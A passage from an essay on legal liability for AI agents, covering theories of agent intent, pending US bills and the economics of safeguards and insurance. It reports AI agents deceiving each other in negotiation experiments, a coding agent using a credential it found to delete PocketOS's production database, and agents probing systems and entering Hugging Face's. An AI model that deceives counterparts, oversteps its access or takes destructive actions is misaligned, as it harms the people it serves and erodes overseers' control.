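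The second reply is that the penalty falls on the people who develop, deploy or use the agent. That makes the duty enforceable, but it means that giving the agent its own duty adds little. A law can require buildings to have wheelchair ramps, and fine owners who don't install them, without giving the buildings a duty. Similarly, a law could require businesses to use agents that obey the law. O'Keefe and his co-authors would object that an agent, unlike a building, can read the regulations. That is a good reason to expect more of an agent's design, but the duty to comply still falls on the owner.

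Some people at the workshop worried that calling the agent a legal actor would draw attention away from its developer. Others thought the agent would need some rights, such as the right to a lawyer and an appeal, for a court to decide fairly whether it had breached a duty. The report acknowledges that some rights may be necessary. But if the furniture maker is the only defendant, its lawyers can defend what the agent did, and the agent doesn't need any rights. The proposal works best when the agent's duty is only a test for someone else's liability, which is very close to the fictive approach.

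### Risky agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reject treating the AI as the responsible actor. They regard AI programs as technologies that some people use and that put other people at risk. They argue that because the programs have no intentions, courts should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards, such as reasonable care. Where necessary, courts could also presume that a program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

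Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. Someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes, and it invents some. They would treat the model as a potentially defective product instead of comparing it to a careless journalist. In their view, its designers should choose training data carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and warn users, and users should check an accusation before they publish it.

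A Georgia court took a similar approach in 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was careless, given its efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users. (The journalist had also worked out that the accusation was false and did not publish it.)

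Ayres and Balkin say that people should generally not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". Their defamation example doesn't quite achieve this. If the furniture maker's clerk carelessly defames Keller, the furniture maker has to pay even if it was careful itself. If an AI agent defames Keller, he has to show that its designer or the furniture maker was careless. Elsewhere in the essay, Ayres and Balkin compare AI to an employee, and if courts took that comparison literally, the furniture maker would be liable in both cases. They also expect that users may one day be able to rely on very accurate models without checking them. Under a negligence rule, fewer people would then be falsely accused, but those who were would find it harder to get compensation.

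Ayres and Balkin's approach has a clearer effect where the law requires a guilty state of mind. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. They would require only unreasonable conduct from the people behind an AI. They argue that the stricter test protects human speakers, who might otherwise be afraid to speak, and that software has no such fear. But developers do fear liability, and one that could be liable for every careless error about a senator might make its chatbot refuse to discuss senators. Users would then lose accurate criticism as well as false claims.

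### Treating an agent's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay separate an agent's legal status from the attribution of its acts, and they place insurance and regulation in a third layer, which they call governance. They think courts can also treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

They support their view of intent with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small server program with a login system while the test environment kept breaking, with missing files, failed permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all the problems occurred at once, apparently because it had to find a completely new approach.

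In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time and regularly misled each other without being told to, for example by inventing budget limits.

Courts often infer that people acted on purpose from the way they persist and adapt, so the first experiment is relevant. But the agent was pursuing a goal it had been given, so the result doesn't show whether an agent that harms someone along the way intended the harm. The negotiations are better evidence because the agents chose to deceive, though many human buyers also exaggerate how tight their budgets are. An AI coding tool designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation, with little human direction. Gervais and Nay take this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a good reason for other researchers to repeat the work.

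The results may matter most as evidence of what companies knew. A business that has read about these experiments and still lets agents negotiate can hardly say it never imagined the agents might lie. Gervais and Nay would use such evidence to show recklessness. They would also count it against a company if it deliberately failed to test an agent.

Gervais and Nay list five factors for deciding whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional: how much initiative it took, whether it persisted, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky or vulnerable the setting was. The first two resemble ordinary evidence of intent, but the last two are mainly reasons to hold somebody liable. It would be odd to say that the agent accused Keller more intentionally because nobody understands how it works. They openly treat legal intent as a tool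 for allocating responsibility. Still, intentional wrongs can lead to punitive damages, and a company shouldn't have to pay those just because its software is hard to explain.

Gervais and Nay argue convincingly that this is not personhood under another name, because a finding of intent in one area of law need not carry over to another, the agent gains no rights, and a human or company remains responsible. It is less clear whether their proposal would close the gap for Keller. They compare the agent to an employee whose conduct binds the employer, which would make even a careful furniture maker liable. But they also describe the agent's conduct as evidence about the employer's own choices, which would not help Keller if those choices were reasonable. In criminal law, they deliberately leave the gap open where no human was culpable and would rely on civil liability or regulation instead.

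### Reading human fault from a machine's behaviour

Mukherjee and Chang call their approach "Operational Agency". Courts would use an AI system's behaviour as evidence in cases against people, treating its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent and its predictions as a proxy for foresight. They would also examine the system's safety architecture for signs of how much care its makers took. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the AI system to the human choices behind it.

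One of the proposal's cases is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A self-driving car operated by the company Cruise detected a pedestrian but, after hitting her, misread the collision as a side impact. It then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after such an impact, and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath. There was no human driver to blame, but the car's behaviour still reflected human decisions, because its developers had not adequately planned for a person under the car.

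An agent's records work well as evidence of whether the people responsible for it showed foresight and care. If the purchasing agent's log recorded a prediction that the accusation might be about the wrong woman, and the agent had no instruction to stop and check, Keller would have useful evidence of a bad design. Using an agent's goals as evidence of human intent is riskier, because those goals may reflect what training rewarded rather than what developers intended. OpenAI, for example, found that its training had rewarded agents for probing its systems, although nobody appears to have wanted that.

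*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* also argues that developers should not escape negligence claims merely because their agent caused an injury in a new or obscure way. Together with Mukherjee and Chang's evidence, this could help many victims who now lose because they cannot show what the developer did wrong, but it would not help if the developer did nothing wrong. In Keller's case, a court that examined the agent's safety architecture might find thorough tests, sensible limits and a filter that catches nearly every false accusation, which would support the defendant's case.

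## Strict liability bills and what each rule would lead developers to do

Under strict liability, the furniture maker or the developer would have to compensate Maria Keller even if both had been careful. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) describes this as shifting risk from society to the companies that hope to profit. Supporters also expect strict liability to prevent harm, because a company that pays for every injury has a reason to look for precautions that a court would not think to require.

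American proposals range from strict liability for developers to immunity for them. The Trump administration would rather rely on the law as it is.

### The case for existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing liability law would do this better than new rules. The administration has otherwise relied on voluntary promises, such as the safety commitments AI executives signed on September 29. President Trump called them "morally binding", according to Roll Call.

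Bessent's sentence is a better description of what the law could become than of what it is. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports few precedents on who pays for what an agent does or on how careful its developer has to be. The White House's legislative framework, as The Fulcrum summarises it, would protect developers when a third party misuses their tools and opposes open-ended liability. So the administration supports suing developers in principle but resists several changes that would make it easier.

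### Who pays, and on what proof

| Proposal | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Introduced in September 2025, no vote |
| CLAIM Act | The developer | That its agent caused the harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
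| ARCH Act | Developers of the most powerful models | That the model caused a catastrophe | Model bill for states, July 2026 |
| RISE Act | The professional who used the AI | For a claim against the developer, recklessness or missing disclosures | In a Senate committee |

The *AI LEAD Act*, introduced by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The last claim is a form of strict liability because it can succeed even if the developer "exercised all possible care", though the victim still has to prove the defect.

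Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. In ordinary product law, the maker of a cracked bottle is liable however good the design and the factory were. An agent that checks identities correctly a million times and fails once is a bit like that bottle. But the bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of the design, so Keller might have to show that a safer design was available. A court could sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself, if accidents of that kind usually come from defects.

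The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, which would help Keller and most of the other victims in the disputes above. However, the bill gives individuals and attorneys general the right to sue. Read literally, this excludes a company such as Hugging Face, even though the bill's findings mention harm to businesses.

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her draft, which Targeted News Service identifies as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. Of the three proposals that would increase liability, it comes closest to strict liability for everyday harm. Its effect will depend largely on whom the final text treats as the developer when one company makes a model and another turns it into an agent.

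The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act, 2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and summarizes the bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, more than 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove a defect. The thresholds limit the cost to developers, but they also produce odd results, such as excluding an accident that killed 99 people and did little other damage. Injuries can, however, be added up over twelve months.

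A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) applies product liability to smaller harms and divides it among developers, distributors and deployers. Both bills state that AI is not a legal person, and neither lets a company argue that its model acted on its own.

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, takes the opposite approach. Suppose a doctor relies on an AI system that misreads a scan. The developer would be immune if it had published the model's test results, intended behaviour and known limitations, unless it had been reckless or worse. The doctor would still owe the patient the usual duty of care. Lummis's office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) denies that this is "blanket immunity". That is fair, because the bill applies only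 when licensed professionals use AI to serve clients, so it would not cover the furniture maker's purchasing agent.

None of the four appears to have become law. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists three senators who joined that bill in March 2026 but no votes on it, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* shows Lummis's bill still in the committee that received it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put liability rules much like Durbin and Hawley's into a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month. The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will lapse on January 3 unless the Senate acts first.

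### A $2 million safeguard

Suppose a developer's agent has a 4% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm to strangers. A monitoring system that costs $2 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. The average yearly harm would fall by $3 million, from $4 million to $1 million, so the system is worth its cost. Whether a developer that cares only about profit will buy it depends on the liability rule.

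| Rule | Average yearly cost without the safeguard | Average yearly cost with it | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2.0m | No |
| Negligence | $4.0m | $2.0m | Yes |
| Strict liability | $4.0m | $3.0m | Yes |
| Strict liability, developer has $30m to lose | $1.2m | $2.3m | No |
| Strict liability, victims prove half their cases | $2.0m | $2.5m | No |

The negligence row assumes that the court applies American judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. The safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent an average of $3 million in harm, so a developer without it pays for every accident, while a developer with it pays for none. Under strict liability, the developer also buys the safeguard but still pays for the accidents it doesn't prevent.

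The two rules differ more when the victim can't see what precautions the developer could have taken. Suppose the developer's engineers know of a second safeguard that costs $400,000 and would cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%, reducing expected harm by $500,000. Under negligence, the developer has a legal incentive to install it only if a future victim is likely to find out that it existed. Under strict liability, installing it saves the developer an expected $100,000 whether or not a victim would ever find out about it.

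Strict liability doesn't help much if the developer cannot pay the damages. A developer with only $30 million to lose would spend $2 million on the safeguard to cut its expected liability by $900,000, which is 3% of $30 million. Argentina's undercapitalised AI company poses the same problem. Negligence does slightly better because a careful developer escapes liability altogether. A developer needs $50 million in assets before the safeguard is worthwhile under negligence, compared with about $67 million under strict liability.

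The last row matters because agents are hard to trace. If logs are missing or several companies' agents were involved, victims may prove only half their cases, and the developer then treats $100 million of harm as $50 million. A court could correct for this by doubling damages in the successful cases. Under negligence, the two figures for half proof would both be $2 million, but victims would also have to prove carelessness, so they would probably win fewer than half their cases.

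For this developer, the AI LEAD Act would work much like the negligence row. Omitting the safeguard would look like a defect, but an accident that happened despite the safeguard probably would not. The CLAIM Act would put the developer in the strict liability rows. The ARCH Act would change nothing if the $100 million were property damage, because its threshold is $1 billion. Under the RISE Act, a developer whose customers were doctors would be in the first row, unless a court considered omitting the safeguard reckless.

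### How much gets deployed

A developer also decides how widely to sell an agent, and whether to sell it at all. The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that a negligence rule gives a careful company no reason to limit its activity. A railway that runs its trains carefully pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to run fewer trains.

Suppose the agent brings in $2.5 million a year before the cost of the safeguard. Under negligence, the developer buys the safeguard, launches the agent and keeps $500,000 a year. The remaining accidents cost strangers an average of $1 million a year, so the launch causes a net loss of $500,000 a year. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that loss itself, so it would keep the agent off the market or limit it to less dangerous jobs.

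Courts in negligence cases rarely consider a company's activity level, such as whether it should have sold half as much. This is one of the better reasons for strict liability for AI agents, because a developer can go from a thousand copies of an agent to a million without making any one copy more dangerous.

But the calculation left out the benefit to customers. If the agent were worth $1 million a year more to them than they paid, launching it would leave people as a group $500,000 better off. Strict liability would still stop the launch, because the developer would pay for all of the harm and receive only part of the benefit. Supporters of strict liability sometimes leave out this objection, which is serious for research tools or medical software whose benefits spread well beyond the buyer.

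### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. The fullest account is a public post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, who had an interest in blaming his suppliers.

Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using a credential it had searched for and found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, but Railway's system accepted it for any operation, including deletion, and did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the recent backups, because Railway kept them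 in the same volume. Crane's newest copy elsewhere was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

Railway later changed its system so that deletions no longer take effect immediately. It also recovered the data, so the lasting damage was much smaller than it first appeared. But for a couple of days, four companies could each argue that one of the others should have prevented the loss.

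A common principle, from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to make whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply pay for it. Here that varies by precaution:

- Anthropic could train the model to stop and ask before using a credential nobody gave it for the job.
- Cursor could block destructive commands until a person approves them.
- Railway could restrict what each credential does and delay deletions.
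- PocketOS could keep production credentials where a coding agent can't find them, and store a recent backup with another company.

Railway's fix looks like the cheapest way to prevent this accident, since one change protects every customer from careless humans as well as careless agents. Training the model to avoid such mistakes is harder and less certain, but it would also help people who store their data with other companies. A law that puts the whole loss on "the AI developer" would place none of it on Railway, the company that did the most to prevent a repeat.

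The AI LEAD Act might even apply to Railway. It defines an AI system to include software that uses "other algorithmic or computational methods" to facilitate actions. Taken literally, that describes almost any program, including one that deletes databases. PocketOS could not itself sue under the bill because it is a company. Crane might try to sue for his own losses, and the rental companies would have only their contracts to rely on.

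If Anthropic had to pay for every deleted database, its customers would have less reason to keep backups. A strict liability statute should therefore specify whether courts can still reduce damages when the victim was careless. The AI LEAD Act confusingly makes a developer and a deployer "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of the harm that each caused, although joint and several liability normally means that either can owe the whole amount.

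### Contracts that pass the loss on

Software companies usually use contracts to settle who bears liability. Their standard terms often limit what they owe a business customer to the fees it paid in the past year, and may require the customer to cover claims by third parties.

Suppose the furniture maker pays $3,000 a month for its purchasing agent under terms like these, and the hinge supplier wins $2 million from the developer under a strict liability law. The developer then passes the bill to the furniture maker, so the contract shifts the strict liability that Congress imposed on the developer to its customer. If the furniture maker had lost its own data instead, it could recover at most $36,000 from the developer.

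A lower price can compensate a company for accepting this risk when both sides know how large the risk is. The furniture maker doesn't know how the developer trained the model, how often the model took credentials during testing, or whether next month's update will behave differently. If it finds a problem, it can't retrain the model. It can only limit what the agent may access, and it can do that just as well when the developer pays for harm caused by the model's faults.

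The AI LEAD Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. That would probably defeat the clause that passes on the $2 million, though lawyers would dispute what "unreasonably" means. The ARCH Act would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability, and would exempt deployers and users from its strict liability rule. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the AI LEAD Act would let the victim collect from the deployer, who could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would protect the victim and give deployers a reason to avoid suppliers with no money, but a furniture maker could have to pay for a fault it had no way to find.

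A sensible division of liability would follow what each party controls. The developer should answer for testing and monitoring the model and for how it behaves across its normal uses. The deployer should answer for the permissions it grants the agent, the tasks it chooses and reading the logs. The user should answer for deliberate misuse and obviously dangerous instructions. The AI LEAD Act mostly leaves the deployer's share to state law. It treats a deployer as a developer only if the deployer substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, so giving an agent excessive access would not be enough.

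The RISE Act assumes that a professional who receives good information can catch the errors. This is plausible for a lawyer, who can look up a citation. A radiologist can look at a scan again, but can't discover that the model misses a certain tumour on images from one brand of scanner unless the developer has measured this. The bill requires developers to update their documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new kind of failure, and they can lose immunity for harm that a missing update causes. Because this duty starts only when a developer discovers a failure, a developer that never looks for failures has fewer to document. The duty would work better if it also covered failures that reasonable testing would have revealed.

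### When the harm is larger than the developer

Some possible harms are too large for any developer to pay for, and the worst might leave no functioning court. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic risk, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed collecting the money in advance, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that show the same danger. He would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

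Suppose releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the developer could pay only $100 billion. The expected unpaid damage is 0.1% of the remaining $900 billion, or $900 million. Suppose the weakness that could cause the catastrophe also has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident first. If a court adds $9 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the expected charge is 10% of $9 billion, or $900 million, so the developer's expected liability matches the expected harm. The intrusion at Hugging Face is roughly the kind of accident Weil has in mind.

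The logic is sound, but the right award would be very hard to calculate. A jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would make the award wrong by the same factor. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which Weil would not require. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and this one would be 180 times.

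Punitive damages would also work only if small accidents come first. If a dangerous model behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, there is no earlier case in which a court could award them. A developer could respond by suppressing the small failures without fixing their cause. Punitive damages could strengthen the incentive to prevent dangers that give some warning, but regulators would still have to deal with the rest before a model is released.

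### Insurance, and insurers who would rather not

A legislature could require the developer with $30 million to insure against the full $100 million. A risk-based premium would be at least $4 million a year without the safeguard and $1 million with it, so the developer would install it.

The Texas oil and gas industry provides unusually direct evidence. In 2001 the state began requiring every producer to post a bond against the cost of cleaning up its wells. The economist Judson Boomhower found that some small producers left the business and that those that left had worse environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut production by about 5% on average, while the largest companies' production didn't change. Environmental damage fell sharply. This is what the example above predicts for companies that had been risking other people's money.

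Some insurers are already moving to limit their cover for AI. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and AIG, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. A furniture maker could therefore find that its policy no longer pays for what its AI agent writes or does. The exclusions show that insurers take the risk seriously. Specialist insurers have begun selling separate AI cover, usually with modest limits.

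The closest precedent for insuring against AI catastrophes is nuclear power. Each large American reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. A similar pool for frontier AI would give each developer more reason to care how its competitors test their models. But $16 billion is a small fraction of the damage in the catastrophe Weil's argument considers, and the nuclear scheme also caps the industry's liability, so the public bears the risk of the largest losses.

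### What liability did to safety and invention elsewhere

Workers' compensation is the closest large-scale example of strict liability backed by insurance. American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and larger employers' premiums rise with their claims. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. This supports the idea that companies prevent more accidents when they have to pay for each one. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because employers are easy to identify and their insurers have a century of data.

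Evidence from small aircraft suggests the opposite. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the chance of an accident in those planes then fell by about 14%. Owners seem to have taken more care once they could no longer expect to sue the manufacturer. They retired old planes, for example, and flew less at night. This suggests that deployers and users of AI agents may stop taking precautions, such as keeping backups, if the law protects them too completely. It is a weaker argument for freeing AI developers from liability, because a manufacturer can do little about a plane it sold 18 years ago, while an AI developer can often change its model overnight.

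Studies suggest that liability's effect on innovation depends on how much liability there is and who bears it. Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied American manufacturers and found that liability raised research spending by 15% at the average level, apparently because companies invested in safer designs, but reduced innovation at very high levels. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that patents for medical devices fell by about 14% in states that limited doctors' liability, presumably because doctors had less need for devices that prevented mistakes. Lummis could cite this finding in support of the RISE Act, which leaves professionals liable and so keeps their demand for reliable AI, though it removes much of the pressure on developers to supply it.

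Galasso and Luo also studied what happened around 1990, when patients with faulty implants began suing the chemical companies that had supplied the plastic. The suppliers earned almost nothing from implants, so several stopped selling to implant makers, and patents for new implants fell by roughly a third compared with other devices. Congress gave the suppliers legal protection in 1998.

A company that gives away a model's weights resembles those plastics suppliers. It earns little or nothing from each use and can't control what people build. The ARCH Act would make the company strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of the model for five years after release. Some developers would stop publishing the weights of their most powerful models. The bill's sponsors might consider that a success, since downloaded weights can't be recalled, but it would also deprive researchers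 and small businesses of models they would use harmlessly. A developer that charges for access, keeps the model on its own servers and can switch it off is much less like a plastics supplier.

### Hidden incidents and small companies

Another objection is that strict liability would make companies hide accidents. The half-proof row in the table shows why they might. A developer that installs the safeguard and keeps perfect records pays $3 million a year on average. One that skips the safeguard and keeps records so poor that half its victims can't prove their cases pays $2 million.

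A negligence rule also gives developers a reason for secrecy, in some ways a stronger one, because victims then need internal documents to show what the company did wrong. The two rules differ mainly in what a company risks by disclosing an incident voluntarily. OpenAI admitted that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. Under negligence it can still argue that it was careful, but under the CLAIM Act the admission might concede almost the whole case. Penalties for late reporting would encourage disclosure, as would a rule like the EU's, which lets a court presume a defect when the manufacturer withholds evidence. On October 9, Eastland reports, Trump's AI task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, but it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

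Strict liability might also favour the largest developers, which can afford lawyers, insurance and judgments as large as $100 million. The AI LEAD Act applies to developers of every size, so a two-person company would face the same four claims as Google. The ARCH Act avoids this by covering only very large models.

An exemption for small AI developers, however, would encourage large ones to put their riskiest agents in small subsidiaries, such as one holding $30 million. Large firms have apparently left other dangerous work to companies with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Requiring insurance in proportion to the harm an agent could do, whatever the size of its developer, would be hard on some honest start-ups, but it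 would at least make them pay for the risk they create.
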